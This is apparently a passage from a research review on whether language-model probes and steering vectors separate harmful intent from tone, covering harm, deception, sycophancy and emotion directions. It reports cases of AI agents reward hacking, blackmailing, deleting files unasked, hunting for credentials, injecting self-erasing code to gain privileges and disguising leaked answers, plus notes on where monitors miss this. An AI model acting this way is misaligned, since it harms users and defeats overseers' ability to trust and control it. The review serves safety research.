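### Harmful requests without refusals

Most work on harm directions concerns the user's intent, and most of it has a confound other than tone. Chat models refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request might represent the upcoming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They point out that earlier researchers had found that activations for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones form separate clusters, which could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. The clusters leave out harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

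Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing how the model classified the instruction. They also report that a model may refuse a request it internally classifies as harmless.

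This rules out refusal as an explanation, but it doesn't control for tone. "Tell me how to make a bomb" is neither polite nor rude, and neither are most harmless requests, so the study probably compares harmful and harmless requests only in a neutral tone. A probe that detected only rudeness should then do little better than chance. Alarming vocabulary is harder to rule out. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction could make the model judge the request harmful even if that direction partly represented alarming language.

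Later work examines where in the network the two signals arise. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) divides each layer into its attention component and its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. It measures how much information about harmfulness each component adds and how much each changes the evidence for a refusal. The same approach could show whether tone and intent enter the residual stream at different points.

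Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested whether a harm direction survives when a model can no longer refuse. The study used 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" version of the chat model with the refusal direction removed. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction for each model using 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, then tested it on other requests, including some from collections not used for fitting.

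The average AUC was 0.982, and the abliterated models matched the chat models to within 0.003. Information about harmful requests therefore remains in the activations after refusal is removed, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign requests, the directions caught about 80% of the harmful ones.

Such a probe could easily succeed by detecting punctuation instead of harm. Every harmful request used for fitting ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the ordinary benign ones ended with punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark reached an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything, but less visible differences between the two collections may remain. The baselines included random directions and a measure of how predictable the text was, neither of which tests whether the probe relies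 on vocabulary.

The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer read the activations. One method took each entry's largest value across the request's tokens, and another took the activation at the last token, just before the model would reply. In the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.29). Each direction separated harmful from benign requests with an average AUC of at least 0.94, even on activations read by the other method. Projecting out the last-token direction barely affected detection by the other method.

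There may be no single harm direction to compare with a tone direction. Harm and rudeness directions that are at right angles at the last token could still overlap when activations are averaged over the whole reply. Training can also change the harm direction. In the Gemma-3 family, chat training rotated it by 73°. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a direction fitted on the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat model, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

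Rudeness alone explains Llorente-Saguer's results poorly, for the same reason as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. But Llorente-Saguer lists "stylistically diverse harm" among the conditions the study did not test, so the study can't show whether the directions would still work on a request full of insults or one full of thanks.

### Probes that learn the phrasing

*False Sense of Security* gives reasons to doubt high scores of this kind. Its probes were at least 98% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets. But probes trained on harmful requests from ForbiddenQuestions and benign ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, detected between 0.4% and 15.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, depending on the model. AdvBench is the set Llorente-Saguer used for fitting.

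These figures are far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the probes had learned something that predicted the wrong label. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the benign ones mostly instructions, as the names of the collections suggest, a probe can learn to tell questions from instructions. It will then label AdvBench's harmful instructions as benign.

The study then tested for this kind of error by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. In a second version, GPT-4o also reworded these harmless requests to remove the typical phrasing. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The correct label for both altered versions is "benign".

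| Model | Original requests | Harm removed, phrasing kept | Harm removed, phrasing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three-quarters of the harmless requests as malicious until the phrasing changed. This result would be expected if the probes detected only manner, provided that manner includes sentence structure as well as rudeness. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases also reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on the original datasets, so scoring well on them did not require understanding harm.

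The probes failed partly because their training data contained no benign requests in AdvBench's phrasing, so training did not penalise them for using that phrasing as a shortcut. The activations may still contain information about harm. Wu and Shi's motive probe could not rely on this shortcut because it was trained on the same events with different motives.

The two groups of results can both be true, although they seem to conflict over harmless requests with alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process. The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged many of these requests, which come from a set called XSTest. Llorente-Saguer's directions ranked harmful requests above the XSTest ones with an average AUC of 0.975 or more. AUC measures ranking, while a false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. If ordinary requests score 0, XSTest requests 5 and harmful ones 10, the ranking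 is perfect, but a threshold of 4 flags every XSTest request.

Alarming words do not explain another of Llorente-Saguer's results as easily. The directions told harmful requests apart from XSTest prompts slightly better than from Alpaca prompts (for AdvBench requests, 0.998 compared with 0.992). If words like "kill" drove the score, XSTest should have been the harder comparison. Sentence form might explain the result, since the XSTest example is a question and the AdvBench requests are direct instructions. Comparing requests of the same form would show whether it does.

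Bryan Maruyama and Pace provide an unusual control by testing a model before it has learned anything. They followed the open model OLMo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training). At each checkpoint, they took the difference of means between harmless requests and seven kinds of harmful request, such as violence, financial crime and violations of privacy. Their figures deserve some caution because the report is exploratory and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with AI help.

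The directions reached an AUC of about 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including one close to random initialisation. Even a network with random weights, which can't represent malice, produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn which words the harmful requests contain. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test requests, the early AUC fell to about 0.6–0.8. The AUC on the reworded requests rose unevenly during training and was high in the finished chat model.

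The rise is evidence that training adds something beyond vocabulary, although rewriting can introduce new cues that could also explain it. Maruyama and Pace also tried the altered requests from *False Sense of Security*. When the harmless requests kept the phrasing of the harmful ones, the untrained model scored near chance, at about 0.5–0.7. When GPT-4o rephrased only the harmless ones, high scores appeared early in training again, presumably because the probe could detect the new phrasing.

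An untrained copy of the model would be an easy control to add to a four-cell study. If an intent probe transfers from courteous to rude replies just as well in the untrained copy, then word cues shared by both tones explain the transfer. This control would not test whether the probe detects only tone, since rude words are as detectable from an untrained model's activations as harmful ones.

Maruyama and Pace also found that the seven harm directions were related but remained distinct. The direction for violence stayed close to the one for harm in general, while the direction for privacy violations was much further away. An intent probe trained on deleted backups might therefore do poorly on leaked medical records even if it works equally well in both tones. Researchers should test transfer across kinds of harm separately from transfer across tones, or they may mistake a failure of one for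 a failure of the other.

### Moral, grammatical and economic good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) crossed the moral value of sentences with their grammar, which is the closest any of these studies comes to crossing harm with the manner of speaking. They wrote sentences about acts that ranged from very good to very bad, and gave each act several versions with more and more mistakes. In one version, a sentence about donating a kidney to a stranger became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". People rated that version −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality, on scales from −10 to 10.

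People's moral and grammatical ratings of the 68 sentences were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about a parent abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about funding clean water. Four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had correlations of 0.07 to 0.17, statistically indistinguishable from the human correlation.

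Morality influenced the models' grammar judgments more than grammar influenced their moral judgments. In GPT-3.5 and Qwen, moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and only about 0.05 with people's grammar ratings. The activations showed the same asymmetry. Cho and colleagues built moral and grammar directions from separate pairs of sentences and projected the 68 test sentences onto them. At the layer of Qwen where the two projections were most correlated (0.75), the grammar direction responded to both grammar and morality, while the moral direction responded detectably only to morality.

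The moral direction held up when grammatical mistakes changed the manner of the text. If it tracked only manner, it would have followed the mistakes. This result is encouraging for an intent direction, but grammatical mistakes are a much milder test than hostility because people don't usually treat bad grammar as evidence of bad character.

The asymmetry also suggests using a four-cell study to check whether a direction for rudeness picks up malice. Most of the concern so far has been about the reverse, that a direction for malice will pick up rudeness. If the rudeness direction does pick up malice, the courteous agent that wiped this year's backups might score as impolite. A company that measured tone separately from intent would then have the wrong tone score for the replies that matter most, those that are harmful but polite.

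Cho and colleagues found a similar problem with ratings of economic value. They put an irrelevant object into each moral scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked Qwen to rate the object's economic value. When Qwen saw the objects alone, its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with their prices. When the objects appeared in the scenes, its ratings matched how moral people found the act more closely than they matched the prices, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.24.

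To test whether the moral direction caused these errors, the team changed the activations while the models gave their ratings. They projected each activation onto the moral direction and subtracted twice the projection, which reverses that part of the activation instead of just removing it:

*h*′ = *h* − 2(*h*·*m*)*m*

Here *m* is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. The change made the model's moral ratings agree less with people's. In some of the same layers, it brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. In Qwen, it also raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to a peak of 0.55. Questions about the sizes of animals served as a control.

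Reversing the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse and, in some layers, made moral ratings better. The two interventions have opposite effects on the two kinds of rating, a pattern that fits a double dissociation. The result is less clear for money, because reversing the economic direction had no consistent effect. The peak of 0.55 comes from the best of many layers, so the benefit at a layer chosen in advance would probably be smaller.

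This is better evidence than cosine similarities that a model can represent two kinds of good separately even when its answers confuse them. If the same is true of intent and tone, removing the intent direction should make a model's politeness ratings more accurate. Chat training alone doesn't explain the confusion, because moral and grammatical projections were already correlated in all three open models before it.

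### A secret wish to harm

None of these studies involves an assistant that means harm but behaves politely. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) comes closer. Amram gave a chat model, Olmo 3 7B, a system prompt stating that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. In another version, the secret wish was to become the user's closest friend. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed any answer that a judge model flagged as harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's.

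The detection method uses probabilities instead of activations. A base model calculates the log-probability of each answer twice, once after a short description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a short description of a secretly friendly one. The score is the difference between the two, added up over 30 answers. It separated the secretly harmful model from the secretly friendly one with an AUC of 0.88, and from a model with no secret prompt with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, when asked directly which prompt had produced the answers, reached 0.64 and 0.48.

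In terms of the four cells, both sets of answers are courteous and appear to differ in intent. Obvious rudeness can't explain the result, but a subtle difference in warmth could, because a model that wants to be the user's friend may write more warmly. In one pair of answers about a lazy teammate, the secretly friendly model advises "explaining the issue politely", while the secretly harmful one advises explaining the problem "with their lack of contribution".

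Amram's tests on number sequences fit this explanation. When the models produced lists of numbers instead of advice, the method could still distinguish a model told to love owls from one told to love trains (AUC 0.96), but not the secretly harmful model from the secretly friendly one (AUC 0.52, close to chance). Lists of numbers have no tone, so the method may well have been detecting style in the advice.

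The secretly harmful model also probably had no harmful intent, in the sense of trying to harm anyone. When Amram gave it opportunities to do harm, a judge found harm in 5.8% of 120 answers, no more often than without a secret prompt. The method seems to detect which character the prompt described. A more informative test would use models that actually plant bugs, and would ask both the harmful and the harmless models to write curtly.

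### Lies, role-play and obedience

Deception is usually polite, and many deception probes also learn from examples that keep the tone of the reply constant. The researcher instructs the model to be honest or deceptive, then supplies the same true sentence as the reply in both cases, such as a fact about the blue whale. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the reply.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture deceptive intent instead of the content of the reply.

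The probes performed modestly on realistic deception. Across ten datasets, they averaged an AUC of 0.689 with the standard pair of instructions and 0.721 with the best single alternative. Choosing the best pair for each dataset from a list of deception types, such as white lies, bluffs and concealment, raised the average to 0.797. This last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that deception, like harm, covers several different things, and that one probe is unlikely to detect them all.

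The instruction is the only difference between the two training sets, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction without detecting any intent to carry it out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested this by separating what a reply claims from the preceding prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the usual test, the true answer follows the assistant's prompt and the false one follows the character's prompt, so a probe can tell them apart from the prompt alone. In the stricter test, both answers follow the character's prompt. The table gives AUC for several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

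| What the probe learned from | Usual test | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Scenes with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

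The characters sound more dogmatic than the assistant, so a probe could be using tone as a cue. But the answers are word for word the same in the first two tests, so a probe that responded only to the answers' tone should do equally well in both. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to below chance, so it must have relied heavily on the prompt.

The obedience test separates truth from following instructions. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compares a correct answer in round brackets, which breaks the rule, with a wrong answer in square brackets. Nearly every earlier probe ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. The one exception had scored 0.20 on the usual test, so it probably succeeded here because its direction points the wrong way.

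The probe in the last row is new, and its training data follow the same logic as the four-cell design. Truth and obedience normally go together, so von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an order to answer wrongly, which supplied false answers that followed the order and true answers that violated it. This training makes the perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. The 0.98 with the character's prompt is more impressive, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. The probe also scored at least 0.90 on both persona tests in two Gemma models. Tone is unlikely to explain these results, because a bracketed number has almost no tone.

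This is the best evidence so far that filling the missing cells can repair a probe. It also shows why passing a few tests for confounds isn't enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two others but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so some other confound must have affected it.

A polite but deceptive assistant is also hard to detect, because it may behave like an honest one on the surface. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) looked for directions that separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In layers 5 to 15, the directions separated the two only moderately well, with AUCs of about 0.6–0.8, and the model mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. A probe in an early layer may therefore detect that the assistant is agreeing but not why.

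The new lie probe does not detect deceptive aims either. It counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, so a model playing a flat-earther at the user's request counts as lying. Gupta and colleagues' actors and translators would presumably set it off too. If an assistant misled a client using only true statements, the probe would have no false claim to detect. Natarajan and colleagues' probes for particular kinds of deception are aimed at such cases but have had limited success so far. On a dataset of models deliberately underperforming, the best-matching probe raised the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657.

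## Steering studies: does changing the tone change the conduct

Researchers can test whether tone and intent affect behavior separately by steering the model toward a different mood or manner and counting how often it cheats, deletes files or agrees with a falsehood. This is a more direct test than probing, because even good probes for tone and intent would not show that they have separate effects. If the model's conduct changes along with its tone, the two are connected in the model, although the connection may not involve intent.

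The experiments so far have steered emotions, flattery and framing more than rudeness, and most have measured cheating or carelessness instead of malice.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all 1,200 stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions to get the vector.

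The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions along which its activations varied most, keeping enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then projected these directions out of every emotion vector.

This step probably doesn't remove tone, because neutral transcripts contain little emotional language. A story about a furious man is likely to include furious speech. The "angry" vector directly raises the probability of words such as "rage" and "fucking", and the "calm" vector lowers the probability of "fucking" and "desperate".

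The vectors also capture more than wording. In one test, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. The vector seems to respond to the danger of the situation. It can't be tracking only tone, which is the same at both doses, and it isn't tracking the user's feelings, because the user is delighted.

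The vectors distinguish the user's emotion from the assistant's to some extent. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood, such as an angry complaint that needed a patient answer. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (0.11). Readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with those just before it, but at only 0.59 with those from the user's message. Without this distinction, a monitor could flag the assistant for the user's anger.

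Sofroniew and colleagues then used the vectors to steer the model's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

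The "hostile" vector made Claude avoid an activity rather than become more aggressive. When a researcher adds an emotion vector to a description, the model may treat the vector as information about the thing described. The same vector might act differently when added to the model's own reply, so researchers should report where they applied it.

### Cheating in composed prose

The study also tested reward hacking, which means meeting the criteria for success without doing the task. In one example, Claude failed a coding task several times, and the "desperate" vector became steadily more active during these attempts. Claude then noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem.

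Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more often and adding "calm" made it cheat less often, which showed that the vectors could affect cheating as well as accompany it. The prose also changed, according to the technology news site The Decoder. With "desperate" added, the reasoning sometimes looked methodical and unemotional even as the model cheated. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but it produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and open speculation about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

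A monitor that looked for agitated writing would therefore catch some of the cheating caused by subtracting "calm" but miss much of the cheating caused by adding "desperate". The comparison shows that steering can change conduct without a matching change in tone. A double dissociation would also require a direction that makes the prose agitated without increasing cheating, and neither vector does that.

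Cheating on a coding test is also weak evidence of malice, because it may only be a way to finish the task. Blackmail is closer to harmful intent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the emotion study as finding that the "desperate" vector also increased blackmail and the "calm" vector reduced it. But blackmail can be a means to an end too, so this does not show that the "desperate" vector produced an intent to harm.

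Tone could also change conduct through word choice alone. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes work by Sun and colleagues, who steered three open models along directions for valence and arousal (how intense an emotion is). Steering arousal changed how often the models refused requests and how sycophantic they were. Sun and colleagues suggest that the words models use in refusals tend to be negative and low in arousal. Steering a model toward higher arousal would make those words less likely, and a model that doesn't begin with something like "I'm sorry" may go on to comply.

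A pure tone direction could plausibly make a model less safe in this way without affecting its intent. This mechanism explains refusals better than cheating, which requires the model to write different code. To test it, a researcher could fix the opening words of the reply and check whether steering still changes what follows.

### Relaxed agents and deleted files

The link between unpleasant emotions and bad conduct does not hold in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on destructive actions by an earlier version of the model. The researchers found real cases in records of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. In these cases, the agent had overwritten another developer's work, deleted files nobody had asked it to delete, or altered a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis.

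The researchers cut off each record just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering. They tested emotion vectors, persona vectors and sparse-autoencoder features. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

| Vectors added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
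| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Steering toward pleasant emotions made the agent more destructive, apparently because it acted without considering the risk. Anthropic found the same pattern without steering. In similar records, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think, while vectors for unpleasant emotions and rigor were less active. The steering result is therefore less likely to be a side effect of pushing the activations to unusual values.

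These actions were reckless, but Anthropic did not show that any of them was malicious. It describes an agent that pushes through obstacles when it should stop and consult the user. Recklessness is at most a borderline case of harmful intent, and an agent that plans sabotage might respond differently to steering. For example, making it more relaxed might lead it to skip the planning that sabotage requires.

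The amount of reasoning may also explain why "desperate" increased cheating while frustration and paranoia reduced destruction. An agent can delete the wrong files because it didn't reason enough, but it usually has to reason to find a way to cheat on a set of tests. An emotion that prompts more reasoning could therefore reduce destruction and increase cheating. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models and emotions. Researchers could test it by repeating the steering with the length of the reasoning fixed.

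A monitor that measured unpleasant emotion would have given lower readings before the destructive actions than before the harmless pauses, which is a clear reason not to use hostility as a proxy for danger.

### A risky-code feature that can cause refusals

The system card also describes a feature that reduced misconduct when researchers pushed it in either direction. In the record they used, a user had asked the agent to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the agent had no signing credentials. When it explained this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the agent proposed reading the memory.

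Subtracting the feature made the agent less likely to search for credentials. The idea never came up, and the agent worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also made the search less likely, because the agent stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other cases, moderate steering toward a feature of this kind increased misconduct, and stronger steering produced refusals.

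Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the content of an action and a negative connotation. In this view, a small push makes the risky idea more prominent, so the agent is more likely to act on it, while a large push makes the connotation strong enough to trigger a refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared its emotion vectors with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The ten most similar to the feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

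The feature is only slightly similar to the emotion directions, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three. Each of these accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, so it is not clear that this part causes the refusals. Removing the emotion directions from the feature and steering again would test whether it does. If the agent still refused, the negative connotation would have to lie elsewhere in the feature.

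Still, harm and hostility may really overlap in this case. The model may represent reckless code partly as disgusting. If so, removing all the hostility from an intent direction might also remove part of what makes the model refuse.

Refusals complicate the steering test for a double dissociation. If adding an intent direction reduces sabotage, the researcher can't conclude that the direction represents good intent, because the model may have recognised the harm and refused. Studies should count refusals separately and test several steering strengths in both directions.

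### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that, instead of emotions, the emotion vectors could be tracking kinds of situation, such as an agent running out of options or one with a clear path and the tools to follow it. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also capture their predicament. Steering with "desperate" would then work by making the model represent its options as nearly exhausted.

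If this is right, the vector would have changed the model's apparent circumstances, so the cheating result isn't an example of tone changing conduct. A person with no options left might also cheat, whatever their tone. The Tylenol test fits this reading well, since the vector responded to a dangerous situation that nobody had described with fear.

Peiris also points to the destructive actions, where paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect. Paranoia is an unpleasant emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, but both could fit a situation that calls for care. This may suggest a common cause, although the two could also make an agent think longer for different reasons.

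Peiris's other arguments are weaker. One is that the model should have sounded desperate if desperation drove the cheating. But people often hide desperation, and a model trained to write like a professional assistant might not show it in its writing either.

In another case, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, which it reworked 56 times. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented a wrong final proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers, especially after a long struggle, so both readings predict this.

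Peiris proposes a test using two cases of concealment from the system card. In one, an agent without permission to edit certain files injected code into a configuration file to gain more privileges. It made the code erase itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. In the other, an agent accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it, then widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Both cases came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic did not observe this behavior in the final one.

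Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the cover-ups, but did not report how active the emotion vectors were. Peiris suggests measuring this. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, something else is driving the behavior, and a monitor based on emotions would miss it. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector does, which would make desperation less likely to be the cause.

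The concealment test is very important for monitoring because these agents were deceptive while sounding professional. It is less useful for deciding what the vectors represent. Flat readings would show that concealment doesn't require strong emotion, but the "desperate" vector could still represent an emotion when the model cheats.

A four-cell design would separate the two readings better by crossing the situation (solvable or hopeless) with the emotional language used to describe it (cheerful or despairing). If the "desperate" vector follows the situation in both kinds of language, and steering with it changes conduct in both, that would support Peiris's reading. The Tylenol messages already provide the cheerful half of a similar design, with danger as the situation that varies.

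### Praise and false agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* comes closest to steering tone and conduct independently. It compares sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", which is at least partly a matter of tone, with sycophantic agreement, a kind of misconduct in which the model accepts a claim it can otherwise identify as false.

The training texts vary the two factors independently. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 or that it is 6, and the reply may or may not include praise. The study used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, so ignorance could not explain false agreement. It varied the wording of the praise and added controls that look like compliments but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate". It computed the directions as differences of means.

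The table shows how much steering along each direction changed the behavior it targeted, and the largest change in either of the other two behaviors. The third behavior was genuine agreement, meaning agreement with a true claim. The figures are percentage points, averaged over all the steered layers.

| Model | Direction | Effect on its target | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
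| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Both Qwen models show a clear double dissociation. By Shallice's stricter standard, which compares the directions' effects on each outcome, the Llama result is weaker. Praise steering had a large effect on praise, but it also changed agreement by 7.9 points, about as much as the two agreement directions changed their own targets (7.1 and 7.6). Praise steering may have been stronger overall, and a weaker version might have been more selective.

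Cosine similarities and ablation tests support the separation. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both false and genuine agreement at every layer. Projecting out the praise directions did not impair detection of false agreement. Steering toward false agreement still worked after the researchers removed the directions for praise and genuine agreement.

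Without steering, the model almost never agreed falsely on these questions, so there was little false agreement for the praise direction to reduce. On a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, but the praise direction still had no measurable effect on agreement.

Steering doesn't always separate two behaviors that a researcher labels differently. When Baez and colleagues steered Gemma with vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy, each vector moved both behaviors by a similar amount, between 63 and 82 percentage points. The separation of praise from false agreement therefore reflects those behaviors and not just the method.

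The separation between praise and false agreement may not carry over to hostility and sabotage. A compliment is usually its own sentence, which a model can add or leave out without changing the answer, while hostility can run through a whole reply. Repeating a user's arithmetic mistake also differs from sabotage because it involves no intent to harm. The main experiments steered along only one direction at a time, so they didn't test whether a model can be pushed toward more praise and less false agreement at once.

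### An interaction that could be read but not steered

Researchers could also look for a direction for the interaction between intent and tone, but finding one isn't enough, as a study of a different interaction shows. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined emergent misalignment caused by examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. They gave models eight pieces of advice about money or extreme sports and then asked unrelated questions.

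One experiment tested reckless and safe advice under each of two framings. The prompt either presented the advice neutrally as documents or instructed the model to continue the advice's style, attitude and way of deciding. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Advice | Framing | After money advice | After sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Neutral | 0.0 | 1.4 |
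| Reckless | Continue | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | Neutral | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | Continue | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reckless advice had almost no effect unless the model was also told to continue it. For the money results, the four-cell formulas give 27 points each for the advice, the framing and their interaction. Reporting only the main effects would wrongly suggest that reckless advice is moderately harmful regardless of framing.

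Liu and colleagues then looked for the interaction in the activations of gpt-oss-20B, an open model. At layer 12 of 24, they subtracted the effect of framing on safe advice from its effect on reckless advice. The resulting direction detected the interaction on new questions, transferred from questions about money to questions about sports, and did better than all 100 random directions. It was nearly at right angles to the direction for the advice itself (cosine of about 0.02).

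Steering with the interaction direction failed. When given reckless money advice and the instruction to continue it, the unsteered model gave misaligned answers 20.3% of the time. Subtracting the interaction direction reduced this rate to 12.5% at two strengths, but only to 18.8% at the highest. At that strength, random directions gave rates of 6–22%, and the direction for the advice gave 6.2%. Adding the interaction direction should have increased the rate but lowered it to 9.4%.

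Because adding and subtracting the direction both reduced misalignment, the steering may simply have disrupted the model. Liu and colleagues make no causal claim about the direction. It might still matter at another layer or in combination with other directions, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it. Researchers would need to run the same test, with the same controls, on an interaction between intent and tone before concluding that a model treats polite sabotage as a special case.

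### Pain, photographs and a desk lamp

The choices a researcher offers the model can also make the effect of steering look specific. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a "pain direction" in open models that led fine-tuned models to choose actions such as deleting a user's photographs, while a fear direction of the same length did not. Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) repeated parts of the work with more controls.

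The direction partly reflects vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) built similar directions from static word vectors, which represent each word with the same numbers in every sentence. One version distinguished sentences about pain from everyday statements with an AUC of 0.82–0.88, but from sentences about intense positive experiences with an AUC of only 0.66–0.71. The directions from language models distinguished pain from both, so they contain more than word associations.

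Steering with the pain direction also changed the tone of the model's writing. When Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B with it at a moderate strength on ten prompts ending in "I feel:", nine of the ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid". None of the 160 completions across all directions and strengths mentioned physical pain.

To test conduct, Ferrara offered models two buttons in each of 101 scenarios. In one version, one button would supposedly relieve the model's pain but delete the user's files or photographs, and the other did nothing. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B never chose the harmful button. When steered with the pain direction, it deleted the files in 38.4% of trials and the photographs in 54.0%.

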